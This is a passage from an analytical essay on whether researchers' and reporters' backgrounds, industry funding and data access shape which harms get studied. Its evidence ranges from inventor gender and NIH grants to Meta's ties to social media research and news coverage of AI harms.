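Einiö and colleagues found a similar but much weaker effect among Finnish students who later started businesses. The economists studied 51,186 future entrepreneurs, using chance differences in the share of women in a course from one year's intake to the next. Men who had studied with more women later chose industries that sell slightly more to women. A 34-percentage-point rise in the share of women among a man's fellow students increased the share of his industry's sales that went to women by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 64%. The economists found no significant effect among female entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs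 from richer families turned slightly toward goods that poorer people buy if they had studied with poorer classmates, but there was no such shift among those from poorer families.

In both countries, the people who changed were those who had previously met few members of the other group. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, estimate that differences in college peers explain about a quarter of inventors' tendency to serve customers of their own gender. This estimate depends on an economic model as well as the student data. Bell and colleagues add causal evidence that children who grow up among inventors in a particular technology are more likely to patent in that technology. The people someone knows affect what they work on, even where gender and race play no part.

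Other studies are larger but correlational. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analyzed US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference held over decades and across research areas. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that equal representation of men and women among inventors would have led to about 6,500 more inventions for women's health, an increase of 12%. The difference was smaller in published research, where women's discoveries were 12% more likely than men's to benefit women. These findings don't show what would happen if a company randomly assigned more women to its laboratories, because some women may become inventors out of an existing interest in treating conditions such as endometriosis.

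Rank also seems to affect what people study. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by ten percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. The increase came only from teams led by women, and having more women in supporting roles made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the coeducation study, in which students affected what professors studied despite having no authority. One explanation is that a professor who learns something from a student is free to act on it, whereas a junior inventor has to persuade a boss.

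The match between inventors and users goes beyond medicine. Einiö and colleagues found that women accounted for 54% of the time people spent on phone apps from venture-backed startups. Women's share was nine percentage points higher when all the founders were women than when all were men. In the United States, entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families worked in industries that made about 4% more of their sales to high-income households than the industries of entrepreneurs from the poorest fifth. Across industries, the match by gender barely changed between 1984 and 2014, although women's share of patent inventors rose from 5% to 13%. In the life sciences, however, Koning and colleagues found that the match had weakened. They suggest that funders had begun to pay for research on women's health, which gave men a reason to do it too. If so, money can partly replace personal experience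 as a motive for research.

Research on race shows the same tendency. In *Intersectional inequalities in science*, Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) inferred the race and gender of 1.6 million US first authors from their names. Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial discrimination, Latino authors about immigration and women about gender-based violence. But the social science topics in which Asian authors were most overrepresented, such as stocks, firms and markets, have no evident connection to their identity. Training and the job market probably explain that better than lived experience.

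In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019), Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues examined 157,549 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists. Eight of 150 topics, with an emphasis on health disparities and work with patients, accounted for 37.5% of Black scientists' applications. Topic choice explained over 20% of the funding gap. Black applicants were also more likely to be new to NIH funding and to work at institutions that receive little of it. Some of the difference in topics could therefore come from a difference in resources, since some subjects, such as teenagers' diets, can be studied without an expensive laboratory.

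*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzes NIH grant applications by topic. Fifteen topics made up half of Black scientists' first-time applications and a quarter of everyone else's (calculated from the published counts). Black scientists still wrote only 3.4% of the applications on these topics because so few applicants were Black. Reviewers scored proposals on these topics about as well as others. The topics received less money mainly because the NIH assigned them to institutes that fund a smaller share of their applications. A harm can therefore stay neglected because of how an agency divides its budget, even when researchers want to study it and reviewers approve.

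### How AI researchers see risk

White American men tend to rate risks lower than other people do. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz described this "white male effect" in 1994, after a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards. About 30% of the white men accounted for the whole difference, and the other white men answered much like everyone else. The 30% had more education, higher incomes and more conservative politics than the rest. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that cultural outlook explains the pattern, because men who value hierarchy and individual freedom dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities that give them status.

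If the effect extends to AI, a field full of well-paid white men is likely to underrate AI's dangers in general. That would fit Crawford's complaint that such men overlooked biased sentencing software, but it would not explain her other claim, that some of them feared superintelligence.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, found mainly through AI conference programs. Among these experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In the general public, 22% of men and 12% of women did. Technical ignorance can't explain the gap among the experts, since they all work on AI. Their specialties might explain it if more of the women study ethics or bias and therefore see more failures.

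An average difference in attitudes between men and women is also weak evidence about attitudes in any one field. AI safety researchers are overwhelmingly male. They are also far more worried than other AI researchers, because people who are already worried choose to join the field. Self-selection this strong can easily outweigh an average difference between the sexes.

Tao and Varshney's count is the most direct evidence on what AI researchers choose to study. Women made up 21% of the authors with no paper on computers and society, and 27% of those who wrote only on that subject. A woman was therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a man to specialize in it, but roughly 96% of the women and 97% of the men had never written on it. The estimated shares of Black and Hispanic authors were also slightly higher among the specialists. The white share was higher too, which Tao and Varshney had not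 expected because white authors were overrepresented. The Asian share was 27% among the specialists, compared with 37% among authors with no paper on the subject.

They think that experience of discrimination draws women and minorities to this work. They also note that women tend to enter new, interdisciplinary fields where no male hierarchy has formed yet. The number of women in AI ethics would be the same whether they left computer vision because they had encountered biased software or because they were tired of computer vision conferences.

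Interviews with people who build AI suggest that employers matter as well. Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies based on such interviews in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*. In rich countries, practitioners often treated considering AI's effects on society as a matter of personal preference. In one Australian study, 21 practitioners worried more about complying with the law than about wider ethical consequences. Three technology companies often put customers ahead of groups that their products might disadvantage. Practitioners in poorer countries talked more about the power of foreign companies and wealthy governments. However, the review offers little evidence of what people in most of the world think. Its first search found 27 suitable studies, most of them from North America and Europe, and a second search for underrepresented countries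 found only four more.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) used a survey to compare software practitioners by gender, sexuality, neurotype and region. Many of the clear differences were between the Global North and the Global South, even among people who were otherwise alike. For example, straight respondents in the North answered some questions differently from straight respondents in the South. Country may therefore affect views of ethics at least as much as the traits that American debates about diversity emphasize. National laws and workplaces also differ, so the survey doesn't show that personal experience explains the whole difference.

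People in the same job can also disagree about which AI harms matter most. De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, describes teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organization. Some practitioners there worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others argued for focusing on more immediate problems such as bias and overreliance on chatbots. Both sides often repeated arguments from the media. She proposes interviews and a survey to study how personal experience, employers and news each shape these views.

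### Opioids, unions and gentrification

Demsas supports her claim about journalists with three cases from outside AI. The first is coverage of opioids, which have killed more than 800,000 Americans. As The Argument reports, the economists Carolina Arteaga and Victoria Barone sorted hundreds of local newspapers by political leaning and compared their coverage with local deaths. Right-leaning papers wrote more about opioids where more people were dying of them. Left-leaning papers wrote less overall, and their coverage was unrelated to local deaths. On national television, Fox News covered the epidemic at 1.5 times CNN's rate and 1.7 times MSNBC's.

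This is the best evidence of the three, but it supports Demsas's argument the least. She holds that ideological bias is a smaller problem than the shared background of the messenger class. Yet reporters at left-leaning and right-leaning local papers probably have similar degrees and salaries, and they live in the towns they cover. If their shared social position had caused the oversight, both kinds of paper should have missed the deaths. Coverage instead split along political lines, as an ideological explanation predicts.

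She could reply that a newspaper's politics are a proxy for wealth, since left-leaning newspapers may have readers and editors from the better-off part of town, who are less likely to know anyone with an addiction. Supporting that reply would require comparing newspapers with the same politics but different kinds of staff. Still, Demsas points out that in 2002 a national reporter could not have learned from any dataset what OxyContin was doing to Appalachian towns, so the story depended on people who lived there. Reporting on AI harms that leave no public record depends on local witnesses in the same way.

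The union example fits her claim better. From about 2015, staff at more than 100 American media organizations unionized, and news coverage of the labor movement surged. A Los Angeles Times journalist said that organizing had made him notice labor angles he might have missed. Another journalist went from reviewing heavy metal to reporting on labor after her colleagues at Vice unionized. News outlets ran headlines announcing a national revival, but the share of American workers in unions fell between 2021 and 2023.

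These two cases fit premise 3, since both journalists changed what they covered after their lives changed. But they are only two cases, and Demsas chose them because they fit. There was also real news to cover, as workers at Amazon and Starbucks won their first union elections in those years and petitions for union elections rose by 53% in 2022. Demsas's evidence that unions were neglected earlier is a study in which 0.3% of stories on broadcast networks mentioned them, but the newsrooms that unionized were largely digital. A proper test would copy the design of the coeducation study. Because the newsrooms unionized in different years, a researcher could count labor stories at each one before and after its vote and compare the change with that at newsrooms that had not yet voted.

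Gentrification is the weakest case. Demsas cites a paper on how many urban scholars live in gentrifying areas, and a report that found signs of gentrification in 15% of urban neighborhoods over 50 years and substantial population loss in 26%. She thinks population loss gets far less coverage, but she doesn't count articles on either, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. The share of neighborhoods affected also doesn't measure harm, because losing a home to rising rents is a different injury from living on an emptying street. It is also unclear whether living in a changing neighborhood led the scholars to study it or an interest in cities led them to move there.

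Demsas says she looked for an example that would implicate her own politics and could not find one. A reader quickly replied in the comments that the movement she supports, which wants to make housing and infrastructure easier to build, concentrates on the problems of wealthy coastal cities.

### How large the effects are, and whether they apply to AI

The patent study allows a rough estimate for AI. Suppose women make up 21% of AI researchers and are 35% more likely than men to study a certain harm. If women made up half of the field and everyone's preferences stayed the same, research on that harm would grow by a factor of

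(1 + 0.35 × 0.50) / (1 + 0.35 × 0.21) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. The NIH data give a similar answer for race. Black scientists sent in 1.7% of the first-time applications. If they had sent in 13%, roughly their share of the population, the 15 topics they favor would have made up 28% of all applications instead of 25%, an increase of about a tenth.

Both calculations assume that newcomers don't affect anyone else. The coeducation study suggests that they do, so the true effect could be considerably larger. But even a 44% increase is small compared with the imbalances that critics describe. An increase of that size could determine which of two harms gets somewhat more research. If one harm gets ten times as many papers as another of equal size and tractability, the make-up of the profession is unlikely to be the main reason, and it would be better to examine funding, data or fashion.

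This conclusion is less secure for groups that are almost absent from AI research, such as people who have depended on a food ration. The estimates describe the choices of women and Black scientists who were already in the profession. Nobody knows how different the choices of researchers from the nearly absent groups would be, and the ratio could be far higher than 1.35.

Researchers' backgrounds could have less effect on what gets studied at AI companies, where managers decide what to build and test. University professors choose most of their own topics, so the men in the coeducation study were free to follow a new interest. If AI research follows the same pattern as invention, hiring people from neglected groups into junior posts would change little unless some of them came to lead teams.

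None of this research covers harms that have not happened yet. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over an advanced AI system, so lived experience can't explain who worries about it, though acquaintance might. A study could start with harms that already exist. Some AI laboratories have opened offices in African and Indian cities in different years. Researchers could check whether colleagues who stayed in California or London wrote more about harms in those African and Indian cities after the offices opened, just as the professors' choice of topics changed after women arrived on campus.

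## What social media research has studied, and who paid for it

Researchers have studied the harms of social media for about twenty years, and the software that ranks posts in a feed is one of the most widely used forms of AI. The record is long enough to show which subjects researchers chose, who funded them, and what they did when funding or access to data changed. It is therefore a test of premise 4, that causes such as funding and data access don't explain the skew better than social position does.

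### Industry ties in the leading journals

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how often researchers have ties to the companies they study. They searched a public catalog for articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and arrived at 295 papers by 1,210 authors. For each author, they looked for years in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) had employed the person, funded their work or had an employee who co-wrote a paper with them. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

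A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the journal's reporting period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A Google grant counted even if the paper was about Facebook, because findings about one platform can affect them all.

| Group | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% |
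| Papers with a tie that a reader could identify anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% |
| Authors | 21% |
| Academic editors | 34% |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named | 30% |
| Papers with a tie among authors, editors or reviewers (estimate) | 80% |

More than half of the papers with company ties did not disclose them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The most common kind of tie was an earlier paper written with a company employee, followed by funding.

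Half of the papers can have a tie when only a fifth of the authors do, because a paper needs only one tied author to count. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51% chance of including at least one tied author (1 − 0.79³). The average author had 1.27 company-years, meaning years of funding or collaboration added up across companies, and the highest total was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79% of all company-years. If all tied authors had received equal support, the top tenth would have held about 48%, so support is unequal even among those who get it.

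Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie to a company, and those with six or more almost always did. This is partly because prolific authors have many co-authors, and a single paper with a company employee creates a tie. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, policy documents and news. The team doesn't know whether the cause is better data, company publicity or the researchers themselves.

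Editors and reviewers decide what these journals publish. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. An editor with a recent tie handled 35% of those papers, and none of the published papers disclosed the tie. About 11% of the papers handled by tied editors were by the editor's own recent co-authors. This never happened with untied editors. The comparison between editors and authors isn't quite fair, however, because the team also read the editors' CVs. Only 14% of the years of company funding it established for editors appeared in the public data it had used for authors.

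The 80% estimate combines the ties of authors, editors and reviewers. Authors or editors had ties on 194 papers. For the other 101, the team assumed two anonymous reviewers each, with the same rate of ties as the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. A simple calculation on that basis gives 83%, and the team's statistical model gives 80%. The estimate relies on a small sample of reviewers, who may be unusual. It also counts a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Google employee the same as an author with decades of Meta grants. But the team must have missed many ties, because consulting work and unrestricted gifts rarely appear in public records. The figure is good evidence that few papers are free of all contact with industry, but it doesn't measure how much influence that contact had.

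The authors say such contact is hard to avoid. Google and Meta paid for conference lodging for two of them, and Microsoft has funded the research center where those two work. The team has not released its data because it would identify individuals, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

### Users and platforms

The team grouped papers that cite the same earlier works to see whether researchers with ties study different subjects. This produced five clusters of 31 to 82 papers, on misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social networks and political behavior. If ties were unrelated to subject, about half of the papers in every cluster would have them.

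Mental health, social networks and political behavior fit that expectation. Ties were more common in the cluster on misinformation sharing, which has many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were sparse in the cluster on platform dynamics, which has more work on how networks are structured and change. The difference matters to the companies because the remedy for careless sharing is to teach or prompt users, while the remedy for a feed whose design spreads falsehoods is to change the product. The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform cluster but half as many citations per paper.

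This is moderate evidence that company support goes with a focus on users. Headline experiments would be popular even without company money, because they are cheap to run and need only a list of headlines and an online panel of participants. The mental health cluster also had an ordinary share of ties, although Meta faces lawsuits over harm to minors, which give it an obvious reason to steer research there. A company could still influence which questions researchers ask about mental health, but the analysis did not measure this.

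### Industrial selection

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can change what a field studies without changing any scientist's mind. In this process, called industrial selection, the company funds scientists whose interests or methods already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. The funded scientists publish more, get promoted and become editors and reviewers. In heart research, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe, and many of those scientists rose to prominence.

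Suppose 50 researchers study why users share falsehoods and 50 study how feeds spread them, and each publishes one paper a year. A company gives grants to 20 of those who study users, and each of the 20 now publishes two papers a year. The field then produces 70 papers a year on users and 50 on feeds, although nobody has changed subject or altered a result. If universities hire in proportion to published papers, 58% of the next generation will study users. If the company keeps funding 40% of those who study users, their share will reach 66% in the second generation and 73% in the third.

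The shift would be the same whether the 100 researchers were all wealthy men from California or came from every country and class. Industrial selection is therefore a rival to lived experience as an explanation. It also explains how honest researchers can produce a biased field, which answers the common objection that the scientists who work with Meta are good people.

A related strategy is to pay for sound research on another cause of the same harm. Coca-Cola funded work on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial distraction. They see the same pattern in a Facebook study that concluded users were more responsible for polarization than the algorithm was, and in Google, Facebook and Twitter's support for labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing falsehoods.

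Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies seek out prominent scientists or help make them prominent. They also can't tell whether ties to companies change researchers' priorities or companies choose researchers whose priorities already suit them. Following individual researchers would help. Their topics should change after their first company grant if the money changes their priorities, and stay the same if companies chose them for the priorities they already had.

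Industrial selection also requires researchers to begin with varied interests, and lived experience may provide that variety. Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature written for *Science*, describes how the political scientist Adam Berinsky took up misinformation in 2009. He was watching the debate over "death panels" in President Obama's health care law while his mother-in-law emailed him doubts about Obama's birthplace. Another researcher in the feature, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, says that everyone has a story about, for example, an uncle who became radicalized on WhatsApp. Family experience could have drawn people into the field, and company money could then explain why those who studied users published more than those who studied feeds.

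### What Meta wanted and what it got

According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, court documents released in October 2026 show that Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health among young people.

Other passages are about the choice of research questions. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Meta researchers who wanted to run a long-term study of young people with the University of Chicago but met resistance from company lawyers. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes, which could not have found harm. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor describes a plan to work with the National Academies of Sciences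 on young people's mental health and "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore."

O'Connor is a co-author of both papers on industry influence, and she is quoting from documents in an ongoing lawsuit. The quotations are still strong evidence that people at Meta tried to steer research, but much weaker evidence that academics followed. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, writes that Meta does not fund her research and never approached her about her public statements on the subject. boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, credits teenagers for the disagreement and adds that many of Haidt's critics knew nothing of Meta's plan.

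Such denials are compatible with industrial selection, because a company can promote a scholar's work without telling the scholar. But since denials can't count against the theory, it needs other evidence, such as records of grants or special access to data. Personal history is just as inconclusive. Odgers says guns are a bigger danger to American children than Instagram, and mentions that she grew up with guns to show that she isn't biased against them. A defender of premise 3 could argue that her childhood is why she thinks of guns at all.

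### Why so much research used Twitter

Company funding explains very little of why researchers relied on Twitter, now X, more than on any other platform. Only about 1% of authors in the 2026 study had a tie to X, yet Twitter supplied data for a large part of the field. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The work was so common that researchers called it "Twitter studies" (Bastos, 2026, *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets*). In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, a 2024 review, 63.8% of the studies used Twitter. Yet in a 2021 Pew survey, only 23% of American adults said they used Twitter, compared with 69% for Facebook and 81% for YouTube.

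The usual explanation for Twitter's dominance in social media research is convenience, and *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) attributes it largely to how easily researchers could get the data. From about 2010, Twitter let anyone request posts in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program get data from another. Researchers routinely collected millions of tweets a day for free. Facebook sharply restricted its own API in 2018, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data.

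A competing explanation is lived experience, since academics and journalists spent a lot of time on Twitter. If researchers chose Twitter because they used it themselves, their research should have changed little when it ended free access to its data in 2023 and set the price of its top tier at $42,000 a month. But the number of Twitter studies, which had grown by a median of 25% a year, dropped by 13%. That is about 30% below where another typical year of growth would have taken it (0.87 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.70), even though much of the 2024 research probably used data collected earlier.

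Researchers also moved to other platforms. In a talk recorded in Bruns's notes, *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024), the researcher Megan Brown reported that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or switched platforms. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM). Twitter appeared in 45.7% of them from 2012 to 2016, in 24.8% from 2022 to 2026, and in 15.6% in 2026 alone. Reddit rose from 1.2% to 15.4% between the same two periods. Many ordinary users also left Twitter in these years, so the price was not the only thing that changed.

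Data access is only part of the explanation, however. In *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses from researchers about the Digital Services Act, a European law that requires large platforms to share public data. They asked researchers who had not applied to a platform why they hadn't. For Snap, the company behind Snapchat, 23 said they weren't interested in the data and 16 didn't know they could ask for it. For X, one wasn't interested and two didn't know, while 15 objected to the application process. These are small numbers from volunteers, but they suggest that many researchers still wanted data from X after it had become expensive and had little interest in an app popular with teenagers. Researchers' habits, training, age and own media use could all help explain that preference.

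A company's control of data can also tilt research toward users, even when the company doesn't fund it. The data interfaces showed what people posted and shared, but little about what they saw or how the ranking software worked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this pushed researchers to study users' behavior rather than platforms' design. Official partnerships also depended on data that the company controlled. Researchers in Meta's Social Science One program waited almost two years for data, and discovered only after several papers that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. In a later partnership on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission."

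A company that controls the data can therefore have much the same effect as one that funds the research. So for premise 4, funding and data access are partly a single rival explanation, although Twitter's early generosity with its data shows that access can shape a field even when the company isn't trying to steer it.

### American users and American elections

Social media research is less Western than research on AI fairness, but it still centers on the United States. In *WEIRD ICWSM*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) examined 420 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that 27% used only American data and 37% used only Western data. The Western-only share was less than half of what the same group had found at the AI fairness conference. Easy access to posts from around the world probably made social media research more international. Some of the difference between the two fields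 may be artificial, because 181 of the papers did not give users' locations and the team instead used figures on where each platform's users live.

The papers covered the United States about 29 times as heavily as India, relative to population. Studies of American politics commonly appeared as full papers, while work on Belarus's presidential election or Brazil's political crisis appeared mostly as posters and dataset descriptions. Saha and Chandrasekharan estimate that politics grew from 3.8% of the conference's content in its first five years to 11.8% in the latest five.

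Social position explains the research better here than it did with Twitter. Researchers' locations were clearly associated with the places they studied, and 72% of the papers came from teams based in a single country. This pattern fits premise 3, if living through an election counts as experience of the harm. But it fits practical explanations equally well, since a researcher in Ohio reads English, knows American politics and can easily recruit American participants. Companies also had some influence. Meta's largest partnership with outside academics concerned an American election, and Meta has not repeated it in any other country.

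The gap is wider in research on misinformation. Ronzani (2025) reports in *Towards the study of world misinformation* that recent reviews place more than 80% of this research in the Global North. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) found that 78% of experimental studies drew their samples from the United States or Europe, which together have about 13% of the world's people. Ronzani attributes much of the gap to online panels such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose members tend to be young, educated and urban. Whatever the researcher's background, these panels exclude people in refugee camps, people who can't read and people who hear false rumors on the radio or at the market.

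The omission affects what the field knows. Media literacy training improved people's judgment of false news in an American study, but similar training in India did not reduce belief in false claims. A game meant to build resistance to misinformation had worked with Western players but had no measurable effect in rural India, possibly because many participants had little experience with such games. Company funding does not explain this gap well, because in 2018 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, paid for misinformation research that included projects in India and Brazil.

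### Foundations and the US government

Funders other than companies also had preferences. After the 2016 US election, American foundations put large sums into research on online falsehoods and democracy. The Knight Foundation, a charity that supports journalism, announced nearly $50 million in 2019 for university centers and other groups working on technology and democracy. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, also supported work on misinformation. This money is one plausible reason the field concentrated on American politics, since the funders were American and were responding to an election in their own country.

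Misinformation research later came under political pressure. Researchers had found that misinformation in the United States circulates more among conservatives. In one study of the 2020 election, conservatives made up most of the audience for 97% of the Facebook posts linking to stories that fact-checkers had rated false. Because most academics lean left, Republican politicians accused the field of bias. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, opened an investigation, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading research group, stopped its rapid work on elections. In April 2025, under President Trump, the NSF announced it would no longer support research to combat misinformation that could be used to restrict protected speech. It then canceled hundreds of grants, many on misinformation or diversity.

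The cuts offer a good way to separate the effect of funding from that of lived experience, because the NSF's policy change did not affect personal experiences such as the emails from Berinsky's mother-in-law. If American researchers who depended on federal grants abandon the subject while European colleagues continue, money was keeping them in it. The comparison would have to allow for fear as well as lost income, because misinformation researchers have also faced lawsuits and death threats. Counting papers with "misinformation" in the title would exaggerate the decline, because some researchers now write about "rumors" or "conspiracy theories" instead. The political scientist Rebekah Tromble told Pulitzer Center that the word "misinformation" had become politically risky before the cuts.

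### Was misinformation over-studied?

If misinformation does little damage, the large literature on it is a clear case of skewed attention, probably reflecting the worries of educated people who follow politics closely. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues came close to saying that it does little damage. They argued that public debate exaggerates how much false content the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible for this exposure, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarization. They found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who look for it.

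Ullrich Ecker and colleagues defended the opposite view in *Nature* the same week, and at greater length in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025). They replied to claims that misinformation is rare and has no effect on behavior, arguing that it is fairly common under any reasonably inclusive definition and that there is good evidence it influences important beliefs and actions.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A 2020 study found that fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, or about 38 seconds for someone who spends seven hours a day on media. But a true story can also mislead. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine, although nobody had established that the vaccine caused the death. More than 54 million Americans saw it on Facebook. Jennifer Allen and colleagues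 estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen misleading stories of this kind. They combined an experiment on people's intentions with earlier data on how often intentions lead to action, so the estimate is less certain than a count of vaccinations. If it is roughly right, counting only fabricated news misses most of the harm.

The two sides also differ over how to weigh average effects against extreme ones. Millions of people came across the false claim that Democrats were holding children in a Washington pizza restaurant, and one man went there and fired a rifle. If one reader in a million acts on a falsehood, an experiment with 10,000 participants has about a 1% chance of including such a person and will almost certainly find no effect. Nyhan, who has urged colleagues to stop blaming misinformation for all the world's problems, agrees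 that the harm is probably concentrated among the heaviest consumers. Ecker's co-author Stephan Lewandowsky compares the wider effect to climate change, which makes floods more likely without being the sole cause of any one flood. The comparison is reasonable, though misinformation researchers mostly lack climate scientists' ability to estimate how much the odds change.

The harm from misinformation may also be hard to reduce. In experiments by Thomas Wood and others, corrections reduced false beliefs quite well but did not generally change how people voted or whether they got vaccinated. If that holds more widely, many more studies of corrections would prevent little harm, even if misinformation is as dangerous as Ecker and colleagues believe.

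Researchers on both sides have industry ties, so those ties don't explain who takes which side. Two of Budak's co-authors had such ties: David Rothschild worked at Microsoft, and Nyhan had taken part in Meta's 2020 election studies. Three of Ecker's co-authors, Lewandowsky, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, had published an experiment on YouTube with a Google employee.

The evidence suggests that misinformation researchers directed their effort poorly. It doesn't show that misinformation as a whole received too much research, because its total harm is too uncertain. A review of 759 studies found that fewer than 1% measured what people did after seeing misinformation, and most of the rest relied on what people said they believed. Budak and colleagues call for more work outside the United States and Western Europe, where they think the harm may be more severe. Another experiment in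 which Americans rate headlines online would therefore probably do less good than a study of the heaviest consumers of false content, or of how rumors spread in a country that few researchers have studied.

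## Which AI harms the news covers

Company money and access to data help explain what academics study about social media. Reporters can write about AI without either, so news coverage is a separate test of whether social position skews attention. Allaham and colleagues produced the most detailed count of AI harms in the news, studying outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

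### Seven kinds of harm

The team searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that used any of 40 terms related to AI. This produced 921,057 links, of which 178,172 were from recognized news outlets. The team's software could download only 31,252 of those, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, classified 20,935 of the articles as describing some effect of AI. It then summarized each negative effect in one sentence, which gave 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.

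Finally, the model put each summary into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers checked samples by hand and found the summaries accurate for 48 of 50 articles. The model's categories also agreed well with their own, as measured by F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The average F1 score was 0.90 out of 1, and the lowest was 0.76, for human-computer interaction.

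An article counts toward every category it mentions, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. They combine the country counts that Allaham and colleagues published.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles | Subcategories | Share per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Job loss, inequality, weak regulation, energy use | 36.1% | 6 | 6.0% |
| Malicious use | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, fraud | 33.1% | 3 | 11.0% |
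| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair decisions, hateful content | 20.1% | 3 | 6.7% |
| System safety and failures | Unreliable, opaque or uncontrollable AI | 19.1% | 5 | 3.8% |
| Misinformation | Falsehoods that AI produces by accident | 19.0% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked data, hacked AI systems | 14.9% | 2 | 7.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, loss of human agency | 9.3% | 2 | 4.6% |

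Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranks first partly because the category is so broad. It has six subcategories, while human-computer interaction has two. Dividing each category's share by its number of subcategories moves socioeconomic and environmental harm to fifth place, though this correction is rough because the subcategories aren't equally broad either. Human-computer interaction stays near the bottom, so its low rank is the more reliable finding. Harms in the human-computer interaction category include emotional dependence on a chatbot, trusting one in a medical emergency and leaving important decisions to software.

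The sample also leans toward American business news. US outlets supplied 64.5% of the articles, and more than a third of those came from Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga and Fox Business. A magazine for investors has reason to write about jobs and competition regardless of who its reporters are. A passing mention of a harm also counts the same as a long investigation.

English-language outlets are only part of the news in India and South Africa. According to a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), AI scams often imitate a person or institution that people trust locally, so reports in other languages are important for tracing them.

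The end date may matter most. In October 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager sued the chatbot company Character.AI over his suicide, and in August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who also died by suicide sued OpenAI. Articles about such cases would often count as over-reliance and unsafe use, so the category might rank higher today. Most newer studies measure the tone of AI news, so they can't show whether it does. The OECD's trend data track themes such as child safety and health, but only in reports of incidents and hazards.

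### Differences between countries and parties

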